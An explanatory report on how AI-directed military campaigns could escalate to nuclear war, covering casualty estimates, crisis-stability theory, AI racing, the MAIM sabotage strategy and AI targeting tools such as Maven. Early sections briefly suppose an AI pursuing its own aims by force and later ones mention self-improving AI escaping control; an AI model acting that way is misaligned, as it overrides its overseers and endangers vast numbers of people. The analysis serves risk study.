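# AI-directed military campaigns, mass casualties and strategic stability

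## AI-directed campaigns, their possible death tolls, and strategic stability

An AI-directed campaign is a military offensive in which AI systems choose most of the targets and moves, or set their pace. Either a government or the AI itself may set the aim. No such campaign has happened, but armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence, process data and identify targets. Sethi (2026) points out in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that these systems now feed, at least indirectly, into nuclear command and control. This consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which governments order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

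The theory of nuclear crises is relevant to how AI could turn an offensive into mass death. An offensive against a nuclear-armed state may become a nuclear war even if it starts with conventional weapons, and the highest estimates of deaths in war are for nuclear war. The theory dates from the 1950s, when American strategists tried to work out what would tempt a government to use nuclear weapons first.

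### Three different wars

In one scenario, a state directs the attack, and its AI may work exactly as designed. The state's leaders want the war and use AI to find targets, assign weapons to them and revise the plan faster than a human staff could.

In another scenario, automated systems on two sides respond to each other with increasing force until the fighting goes beyond what either government would have chosen.

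The remaining possibility is that an AI pursues an aim of its own by force, without orders from anyone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a wider survey of AI catastrophe, similarly distinguishes between human misuse, competitive deployment and "autonomous misalignment" (an AI acting on goals its makers did not intend). It separates these routes because evidence for one step on one route does not carry over to the rest. A drone that can pick its own targets is evidence of what a state could do with drones, but not that an AI would start a war unprompted. The routes also call for different remedies. A hotline between two governments might help if their AI systems were drawing them into a conflict, but it would do little to stop a government that wanted one.

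A real conflict could combine these kinds of war. A government might deliberately launch a limited AI-run offensive, then lose control of events once the enemy's automated defences respond.

### What strategic stability means

Strategic stability, in the narrow sense that American officials generally use, means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who did much to found the theory, applied the idea to crises. In what strategists call crisis stability, neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability concerns a longer-term version of the same fear, in which a government builds more weapons because it worries about being at a disadvantage in a future crisis.

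"Strategic stability" can also mean, more loosely, that the nuclear powers are not fighting each other at all or, more loosely still, that international conditions do not favour war. Russian officials have switched between all these meanings. Chinese officials have at times declined to apply the term to their country, arguing that stability presupposes a nuclear balance.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) uses the term "strategic stability" in close to its narrow sense. This report does too, defining it as a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to start or escalate a war it does not want. War can still break out under that condition, because a government may attack if it believes its core interests leave it no other choice. The theory is therefore most useful for understanding wars that nobody wanted, and less useful for a planned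 war of conquest. It applies least well to an AI with its own aims, because the actors in the theory are governments with cities to lose.

The arrangement depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked first. The usual example is a missile submarine on patrol, which could still fire its missiles after an attacker had destroyed every base on land. Sethi explains that striking first gains nothing as long as the retaliation would do comparable or worse damage. Strategists sometimes use the term "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons, or the leaders and communication links that control them, so thoroughly that no retaliation follows.

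Such a strike would be a counterforce attack, which targets the enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, once modelled a counterforce attack on Russia. Its target list covered missiles in silos, on roads and on rails; bases for missile submarines and long-range bombers; warhead stores; the complex that designs and builds the warheads; and command and communication sites. Planners of this kind of attack leave heavily populated areas off the list.

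Schelling thought counterforce weapons were more dangerous to own than weapons that can only hit cities, although attacking weapons sounds more humane than attacking cities. Missiles that can only hit cities give neither side a reason to hurry, but missiles that can destroy other missiles put a "premium on haste", because whoever waits may have nothing left to fire. An attack is pre-emptive if a government launches it because it believes the enemy is about to strike, and preventive if it does so because it expects the enemy to be stronger later.

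Escalation, a step up in the violence or scope of a war, can come about in several ways:

- Deliberate escalation is a step that a government takes on purpose, such as a nuclear warning shot to halt an advancing army.
- Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the other side the attacker did not foresee. An air force bombs a radar to clear a path for its aircraft; the enemy, which also relied on that radar to watch for nuclear missiles, concludes that a nuclear strike is coming.
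- Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction that sends an unmanned boat into a foreign warship.

AI somewhat blurs the distinction between the last two. For example, a commander might switch on an automated defence that then follows its rules and fires in a situation its programmers did not foresee. The commander would have authorised the system without intending that shot.

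### How many people a nuclear war could kill

*Plan A*, a simulation of a war between the United States and Russia, gives a widely seen estimate of the immediate toll. Princeton University's Science and Global Security group (SGS) released it as a four-minute video in 2019. The group drew on independent assessments of both countries' forces, war plans and likely targets, and estimated casualties with NUKEMAP, a tool that calculates the effects of a nuclear explosion. Glaser (2022), one of the simulation's makers, goes through a revised version phase by phase in a lecture also titled *Plan A*.

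The scenario begins with a conventional war. Russia fires a single nuclear warning shot from near Kaliningrad to stop a NATO advance, and NATO answers with one tactical nuclear air strike. Russia then sends 300 warheads against NATO bases and troops, NATO replies with about 180, and within several hours 2.6 million people are dead or injured. Next, NATO aims 600 warheads at Russia's nuclear forces. Russia launches on warning, firing when its sensors report incoming missiles and before they land. This phase adds 3.4 million casualties in 45 minutes. In the last phase, each side aims five to ten warheads at each of the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres, killing or injuring 85.3 million more people in another 45 minutes. The total is 91.5 million casualties, including 34.1 million deaths.

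More than nine-tenths of the harm comes from the decision to hit cities. But the count covers only the immediate effects of the explosions, not fallout, so it understates the harm from the counterforce phase. In an NRDC calculation that Glaser presents, an attack on a single Russian missile field, at Kozelsk, about 150 miles from Moscow, would cause several million deaths in the surrounding region. That is comparable to the total number of dead and injured in *Plan A*'s entire counterforce phase.

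Glaser told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that he and his colleagues meant the simulation to explain how countries can get from a conventional war to the worst case, not to forecast a war or show its most likely outcome. The 34 million deaths would occur if every phase happened.

Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions in a nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail, even in countries that took no part in the war. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites 2022 estimates by Xia and colleagues of over 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

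Xia and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the effects of six amounts of soot from nuclear war. The US-Russian case assumes that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit urban targets, some of them in China, Japan and western Europe. The fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and calories from the world's main crops fall by around 90 per cent within three or four years. The attacks kill about 360 million people directly, and 5.3 billion have no food by the end of the second year. The cases for India and Pakistan range from 100 small warheads, with 27 million direct deaths and 255 million people without food, to 500 larger ones, with 164 million direct deaths and 2.5 billion people without food.

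The number of people who starve also depends heavily on what survivors do. The headline estimates are for a world in which all international food trade stops and farmers keep feeding animals half of the usual feed grain. If people ate all of that grain themselves, wasted nothing and shared food evenly across the world, there would be enough for everyone in the same models, even at the soot level of the worst India-Pakistan case. Such even sharing is hard to imagine after a nuclear war, but whether 2.5 billion people starve or none do at that soot level depends on politics.

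Researchers disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the atmosphere. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's team with Reisner and colleagues, who predict that less soot would form and spread, with milder results. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists have long divided on this question according to where they work. Those at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in an aggressive nuclear posture has influenced their judgement. That possibility is a reason to read their papers closely, but it does not settle how high the smoke from a burning city would rise. Studies from both camps largely agree that substantial cooling would follow if large amounts of soot rose high into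 the atmosphere.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, contains no death toll. The committee did no modelling of its own, did not link particular wars to particular outcomes, and had no mandate to consider fallout. It proposed four wars for future modellers to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and judged that a state would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. According to the committee, uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the crop failures, and is relatively large for the fires and for human behaviour.

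The 5 billion figure is extreme compared with those scenarios, since it assumes more than twice as many warheads as the committee's largest war. The 2 billion figure is harder to dismiss because one of Xia's India-Pakistan cases reaches it with only 250 warheads, well within the committee's range. Objections to it therefore have to concern the assumptions about soot or food rather than the size of the war. A United Nations panel is also studying the question, and Ross expected its report in 2027.

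Even the worst of these cases falls short of extinction. Xia and colleagues assumed a world population of 6.7 billion, more than a billion of whom would still have food at the end of the second year. *Extinction of the human species* describes nuclear war as unlikely to end humanity directly. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims extinction would follow has to explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all fail to survive, and that a large death toll does not explain this.

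### Autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes autonomous weapon systems as machine-based weapons that, once activated, can "identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". We found no published estimate of the deaths from their mass use to compare with the nuclear figures, though one may exist. The literature does contain claims about what these weapons could do.

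*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. The arithmetic is correct. If each drone takes up 16 cubic centimetres, about the size of a large beetle, eight billion would fill 128,000 cubic metres, the volume of a building 100 metres long, 64 wide and 20 high. But storing the drones would be easier than building them, powering them, carrying them to eight billion people and getting them past walls and defences, and the hangar's volume has no bearing on those steps.

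*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) reports Kallenborn's 2020 argument for classing swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that cheap automated weapons would lower the barriers to large-scale violence for both terrorist groups and armies, and would let an aggressive state attack without risking its own soldiers. Both arguments concern potential harm, and neither includes an estimated death toll.

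There is little combat experience to draw on. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that a fully autonomous drone was probably first used in battle in Libya in March 2020. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* is more cautious and quotes the United Nations passage behind the claim, which says that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" hunted down retreating forces. The "or" makes it unclear which of the two did the killing.

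Conventional weapons can kill on an enormous scale. *Environmental Health* puts the dead of the First World War at around ten million and those of the Second at over 50 million, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons. Those wars took years and the labour of whole societies, whereas *Plan A* simulates a nuclear war that kills 34 million people within hours. Autonomous weapons might reduce the time and labour that conventional killing on this scale requires, but nobody has shown by how much.

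### Where AI changes the toll

Nuclear weapons dominate these figures because of the energy they release and the fires they start. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, nuclear weapons caused the destructive power of the world's explosives to grow ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. AI does not increase a warhead's yield, and every death in *Plan A* could occur without machine learning.

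New weapons are the exception. According to the same work, AI-driven research could produce an engineered pathogen able to kill most people on Earth unless very substantial preparations had been made against it. Nobody is known to have built such a weapon, and releasing it would not require a military campaign.

Given existing arsenals, AI matters for how likely nuclear war is, how fast it would unfold, and how much control people would keep over it. Horowitz collects the arguments for these effects. Better surveillance might put submarines and mobile missiles at risk and tempt a frightened government to fire first. Faster conventional fighting might push governments towards launch on warning, or towards pre-delegation, which authorises subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. Officers might also accept a machine's output without checking it, a habit called automation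 bias. *Plan A* gives a rough idea of the stakes. In its scenario, the war has caused about 6 million casualties when the counterforce phase ends and over 91 million once both sides have attacked cities, so halting it between those points would prevent some 85 million casualties.

Horowitz also presents the opposing argument, that armed forces want systems that work, leaders dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, and faster detection of a launch could allow more time to think. He doubts that anyone can settle the question empirically yet, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is at too early a stage. He expects each state's choice to depend on its second-strike capability, because the more confident a state is that its forces would survive an attack, the less reason it has to take risks with AI. By that reasoning, the governments least sure that they could retaliate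 are the most likely to hand dangerous decisions to machines.

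## Why a state might strike first

A government that trusts its forces to survive an attack can wait out a crisis. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that having nuclear weapons was not enough to put the two superpowers in that position, although most Western commentators at the time thought it was. Albert Wohlstetter, who worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, complained that people counted the weapons each side owned instead of those that would survive a surprise attack and could still reach their targets.

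Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had 10,000 warheads, each with its own missile, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would explode in Russia, but Wohlstetter thought the bombers would probably be destroyed on the ground. He estimated that even if the air force spread them over ten sites, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the missiles aimed at it. Any bomber already in the air would have to get past an alerted air defence.

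Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliating force. It has to:

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make and communicate the decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
5. get through the enemy's defences;
6. destroy its targets, even if the enemy has sheltered or evacuated them.

The attacker can study all six, concentrate on the weakest, and choose the day. Wohlstetter also rejected the idea that uncertainty deters everyone equally. American doubts about the accuracy of Russian missiles would not deter a Russian planner who knew how accurate they were.

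Many predictions about AI and nuclear war concern these same hurdles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several. AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers (the second hurdle), help an enemy attack command systems through computer networks (the third), or enable a missile defence that lets nothing through (the fifth). The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

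### The threshold for a pre-emptive attack

Thomas Schelling described how this fear works in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and comes face to face with a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

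A simple rule gives the amount of fear it takes to make shooting look like the safer choice. Suppose that peace costs a government nothing, that being struck first costs it A, and that striking first costs it B, mostly through whatever retaliation gets through. Let p be the chance, as its leaders see it, that the enemy is about to attack. If they wait, they suffer A when the attack comes and nothing when it does not, so the expected cost of waiting is p × A. If they attack, the cost is B. Leaders who want the lowest expected cost will attack when p × A is greater than B, which means when

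p > B/A.

Take A = 100 and B = 80. The threshold is 0.8, so the leaders will hold back unless they are more than 80 per cent sure that an attack is coming. Now suppose AI makes counterforce so effective that little retaliation would follow, and B falls to 20. The threshold falls to 0.2, so the leaders will now start a war if they are more than 20 per cent sure of an attack, even though the enemy has done nothing new and being struck first is no worse than before.

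Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used the same rule in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and called the threshold the "critical risk". It equals the gap in value between no war and striking first, divided by the gap between no war and being struck first, which comes to B/A when peace counts as zero. His analysis explains why nuclear weapons on both sides do not guarantee peace. Leaders may think a nuclear first strike far worse than no war and still prefer it to a large enough chance of being struck first.

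The rule also shows how to make a crisis safer. Ellsberg recommended protecting American weapons from a Soviet attack by putting them in submarines, aircraft on airborne alert, or hardened or mobile launchers, without making them much better at striking first. A Soviet first strike would then bring nearly as much damage on the Soviet Union as waiting to be hit. B would approach A and the threshold would approach 1, so Soviet leaders would prefer to wait even if they were nearly certain of an American attack.

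The rule's most important simplification is that an attacking state loses B whether or not its fear was justified. In practice, an enemy with no intention of attacking would be easier to catch unprepared than one minutes from launching, which would have its forces ready and might fire many of its missiles before they could be hit. Suppose the attacker loses 20 if it strikes an unready enemy and 90 if it strikes one about to fire, with A still at 100. The expected loss is then 20(1 − p) + 90p from attacking and 100p from waiting, so the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.67. AI-aided counterforce therefore lowers the threshold much less if it works only against an enemy that was not about to attack.

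The rule also treats the crisis as a single choice. It ignores that a government that waits and survives may face another crisis next year, and that attacking ends any chance of settling the dispute by talking.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

So far p has been fixed, but the enemy is making the same calculation. Schelling found that if both sides calculated rationally, each side's fear would not increase the other's, although it seems natural that it would.

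In his model, each side has a known chance of attacking without good reason, through irrationality, accident or a motive that the other side has misread. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being caught by surprise −0.5. With those values, a side should strike if the other's chance of attacking without good reason exceeds 0.5. If the chance is 20 per cent on each side, both can see that neither has enough reason to strike, and that the other can see this too, so mutual fear does not add to the original risk. If it is 80 per cent on each side, both attack. Further reasoning about what each side thinks the other is thinking does not change the result.

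The lopsided case matters most for AI. Suppose one side has an 80 per cent chance of attacking without good reason and the other only 20 per cent. The steadier side expects −0.14 if both try to keep the peace and 0.1 if it attacks, so it attacks. The unreliable side would prefer peace, which is worth 0.46 to it against 0.4 for a surprise attack. But it knows the steadier side will attack, so it attacks too, even though only the steadier side is over its threshold.

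Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when the two sides took turns, but the number of turns could matter. A 3 per cent chance of an irrational attack at each turn adds up to 53 per cent over 25 turns. That is above the 50 per cent limit in his example, so whichever side moves first attacks at once. If AI-run forces made more decisions during a crisis without making each one safer, the danger could grow. It would not grow if the total chance of an irrational attack stayed the same, spread over more decisions.

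Fear builds on itself when people react without calculating. A burglar who sees a householder's hand shake becomes more likely to fire, and the householder notices and shakes more. Schelling found that fear can also build when both sides calculate their responses. Each side has a warning system that can miss a real attack or mistake a flock of seagulls for one. A government that grows more afraid may tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to be surprised by a real attack but more likely to attack by mistake. The other side sees the added danger and lowers its own standard of evidence.

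Whether this spiral settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each one-point rise in one side's chance of a mistaken attack raises the other's by half a point. An initial rise of one point then grows to about 1.33 points and stops. If each side responds with more than a full point, the rise has no limit in the model. The spiral settles only if the two responses, multiplied together, come to less than 1.

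Schelling concluded from this work that a side that is dangerously capable of surprise attack should visibly reduce that capability, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to business partners who do not quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

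### One number for two sides

In the 1980s RAND analysts tried to use these ideas to assess real arsenals. Kent and Thaler's *First-Strike Stability* (1989) set out a method for judging nuclear forces by whether either superpower would think the other had a motive to strike first. Their index divides each side's losses from striking first by its losses from being struck first, then multiplies the two ratios. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first.

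In the worked example, B is 80/100 for both sides, so the index is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If AI-aided counterforce cuts B to 20 for one side only, the index drops to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Even that probably understates the change. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet forces could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one, but they would be formidable in an American first strike. The United States would gain more by going first, and the Soviet Union would lose more by going second, so both thresholds would fall. Soviet leaders would then need less evidence of an American attack to prefer striking, just when they had better reason to expect one. An AI system that found missile launchers in time to destroy them would have the same double effect. If it raised the rival's cost of being struck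 first from 100 to 160, the rival's ratio would fall to 0.5 and the index to 0.10.

A single index can hide something that matters in Schelling's model. In a hypothetical example, each side sees a 30 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own.

| Situation | First side's threshold | Second side's threshold | Index | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI-aided counterforce | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | Both wait |
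| First side gains it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | First side attacks, and the second attacks because it expects this |
| Second side also has more to lose | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | First side attacks, and the second attacks because it expects this |
| Both sides gain a smaller advantage | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Both wait |

Two of these situations have an index of 0.16, but only one of them leads to war. The lower of the two thresholds determines the outcome, so anyone using the index to judge the effect of AI would also need both ratios.

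RAND's findings for the last years of the Cold War were fairly reassuring. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. It also warned that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability, and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side deployed them mattered more than the total. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) again judged stability to be robust, but found that it would generally suffer if either superpower built a nationwide missile defence to compete with the other's missiles. Although a missile defence kills nobody by itself, it lowers B by stopping some of the retaliation, as better counterforce does.

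### Leaders who do not calculate

No head of government is known to have worked out B/A in a crisis, and leaders have sometimes acted as though the threshold were very high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviet Union would go all the way to war at between one in three and even. The United States had many more nuclear weapons, and some of his advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. His estimate covered war in general, so it was not quite p, but a leader who feared war that much and had a threshold of 0.2 would have had a reason to strike. Either Kennedy thought even a one-sided nuclear war would be far worse than a threshold of 0.2 implies, or he was not reasoning this way.

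Leaders have good reasons not to strike first. A leader who orders a first strike is certain to start a nuclear war that waiting might have avoided. Leaders may also distrust the estimate of p, which comes from officials with incomplete evidence and, sometimes, strong opinions about the enemy. Both reasons make a government slower to attack than it would be if it relied on B/A alone.

Ellsberg allowed that Soviet behaviour might be impulsive, badly coordinated or the work of subordinates acting without permission. Schelling thought that even a responsible government with cool-headed leaders was an imperfect decision system. Its hurried decisions could depend on who was in the room, which studies the staff had finished, and how forcefully one adviser spoke.

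These objections rule out using B/A to predict when a government would attack, but they weaken it less as a guide to what makes an attack more or less likely. Ellsberg argued that a large margin in favour of waiting also protects against uncalculated behaviour, because the worse a first strike looks, the more trouble leaders will take to prevent accidents, hasty decisions and unauthorised launches. He described his framework as "a machine for asking useful questions" and did not expect it to supply answers. He complained that policymakers who dismissed such models as too simple then relied on cruder ones that they had never written down.

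AI could make governments follow the rule more closely. A leader who hesitates at a 30 per cent chance of attack may be influenced by dread, doubts about the intelligence, or a sense of what the other leader is going through. A planning system built to minimise expected losses would lack these influences unless its designers had included them, and would recommend an attack as soon as p passed B/A. Rendall and colleagues cite a related argument by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. They acknowledge that AI may also help, since it could be less prone to the emotions and errors of judgement that lead people to misread an enemy. Which effect is larger probably depends on how the system is built and how readily people overrule it.

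### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

States have fought preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and some researchers expect advanced AI to create the same fear.

This advantage would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at nearly all mental work, or from the superintelligence that might follow it. If such systems could speed up research, including AI research, a small lead might grow into a very large one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" if it would let its owner take control of everyone else, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. They count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, meaning risks of at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. The immediate deaths in *Plan A* would be well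 below that number.

They think preventive war is especially plausible when the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Such a promise is hard to make credible because a state that intended to exploit its advantage would say the same thing as one that intended to share it. By the time other states could tell which it intended, resistance might be useless.

People who favour racing to AGI often argue that if the other side is going to race, their own side should get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In their example, if both countries hold back, each gets 3 points; if both race, each gets 2; and if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They say that only the order of these numbers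 matters.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that this picture omits some costs of racing, including the danger of war. Subtracting an arbitrary 1.5 points from any country that races shows how such costs could change the decision. A country that raced while its rival held back would now get 2.5 points, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so it should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If its rival were certain to race, it would still do better by racing, with 0.5 points rather than 0. The problem then comes close to Schelling's, because both sides prefer mutual restraint and each side's choice depends on whether it believes the other will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think the United States and China are locked into a race yet, and they argue that what one country does affects whether the other races.

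American politicians increasingly talk as though an AI race had begun. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China called for a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, see several ways in which such a race could lead to war. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count aircraft or missiles, and the available tests are imprecise, so two rival governments could each conclude that they would win a war. Secret cyberattacks could make this mistake worse, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. An AI race would also raise the stakes in the dispute over Taiwan, which could already bring China and the United States to war, because a large share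 of the world's advanced chips comes from the island.

The same paper gives strong reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence does not exist, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to destroy the programme. Above all, the two leading countries in AI are both nuclear powers, and it is hard to imagine either of them starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless computing work. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba rather than accept a shift in power, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

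The B/A rule can also express these arguments, with p now standing for the chance that the rival's project will succeed and be used against others. For a country considering bombing a nuclear power's data centres, B includes a risk of nuclear war, so the threshold is very high. The threshold could be low for a country that has a cheap and deniable way to sabotage the project.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

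*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, sets out a strategy based on such sabotage. It calls the strategy "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this, so none should make the bid. The paper presents MAIM partly as advice and partly as a description of the position that the leading AI powers are already in.

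A state has a reason to stop a rival from building a superintelligent AI whether or not it expects the rival to control the AI. A rival that controls it can dominate everyone else, and a rival that loses control of it puts everyone in danger, including itself.

A state could act against a rival's AI project in stages. It would first use spies to learn how advanced the project was. It might then interfere covertly, for example by having an insider damage a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the project's computers or power supply, and after that bomb the data centres. As a last resort, it would threaten a wider conflict.

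Under MAIM, a state that relies on sabotage must act before its rival's project succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to stop it. This makes MAIM less stable in one respect than nuclear deterrence, where a state with a second-strike capability loses little by waiting. Schelling worried that counterforce weapons created the same premium on haste. The pressure to act early grows if the rival is also strengthening its defences, since an attack that would work this year might not work next year.

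Critics have asked whether states could detect a dangerous project in time. The imprecise tests that make it hard to compare two countries' AI would also make it hard to tell whether a rival was five years or five months from superintelligence. The proposal relies on espionage to address this. Large AI projects are difficult to hide because they need many employees and enormous data centres. Spies might well find the data centres and even read internal messages, but it is less certain that they could learn what a model will be able to do when its training ends, because its own developers often do not know.

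The line that a state must not cross is also unclear. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about AI systems taking over AI research and rapidly improving themselves, but this might begin gradually. Rendall and colleagues say that its early stages are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers, and that no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's project in response. The proposal's remedy is for states to state in advance what they would respond to, and how. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that the plan would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence.

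Sabotage could itself start the war. Its proponents suggest beginning with the mildest measures and building data centres far from cities, so that even a missile strike would kill few people. This would not stop the victim from retaliating, and it could make the strike easier to order. The threat would also deter a rival only if the rival believed that a government would bomb a nuclear power's territory over a computing project. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, citing two 2025 papers, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, and another by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND.

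Gentler forms of sabotage avoid that difficulty but may not achieve enough, and researchers disagree about whether cyberattacks alone could stop a major project. If sabotage has a probability s of working, then under the threshold rule it is worthwhile only when p is greater than B/(s × A). Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival dominated it and 5 by launching a cyberattack, which has a one-in-four chance of stopping the project. The threshold is then 5/25, or 0.2. If there is also a 10 per cent risk that the victim responds with a war in which the state would lose another 100, B rises to 15 and the threshold to 0.6.

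These numbers are invented, but they show how much the decision to strike depends on the rival's expected response. A government that thinks it can sabotage a project without provoking retaliation may do so on weak evidence, and if it has misjudged the rival, the result is inadvertent escalation. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in a further article, defending deterrence as the best option available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see carefully designed deterrence as a possible part of the alternative to a race, but put more weight on cooperation between the countries that would otherwise be racing.

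## How AI speeds up an offensive

An attacking force has to find targets, identify and track them, choose weapons, get approval, strike and check the results. Armed forces call this sequence the targeting cycle, or the "kill chain". The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) divides it into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists the same six.

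AI can shorten most of these steps, some more than others. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir and used by American forces in their 2026 campaign against Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using software to search drone footage.

### From finding a target to checking the damage

AI saves a great deal of time at the start, because cameras record far more than people can watch. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Maven's image-recognition software searches the images first and puts a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Maven also combines radar, intercepted signals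 and other data on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The British Army says AI has cut the time for a battlefield analysis at corps level, which covers tens of thousands of soldiers, from 72 hours to one, Army Technology reported.

Someone then has to decide whether the object in the box is a missile launcher. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, according to Defense Department data cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Human analysts managed 84 per cent in tests. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that camouflage causes automatic targeting to miss more than half of the targets at the front.

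Language models add errors of their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described one in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. A model that Israeli forces used to translate intercepted Arabic confused "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught the mistake, but Khlaaf worries about systems in which several error-prone tools feed into one another. If five tools in a row were each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 59 per cent of the time.

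An attacker has to keep a mobile target in view until the weapon arrives. Software can follow a vehicle through hours of video without getting tired, but the number of drones and satellites overhead limits how many it can follow.

To help officers choose a weapon, Maven ranks the available aircraft, ships and batteries by distance, fuel and time to strike. It also accounts for stocks and how weapons performed against similar targets, according to a Guardian report relayed by The Decoder. Officers used to do this by moving data by hand between eight or nine systems. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven in US Army exercises matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people.

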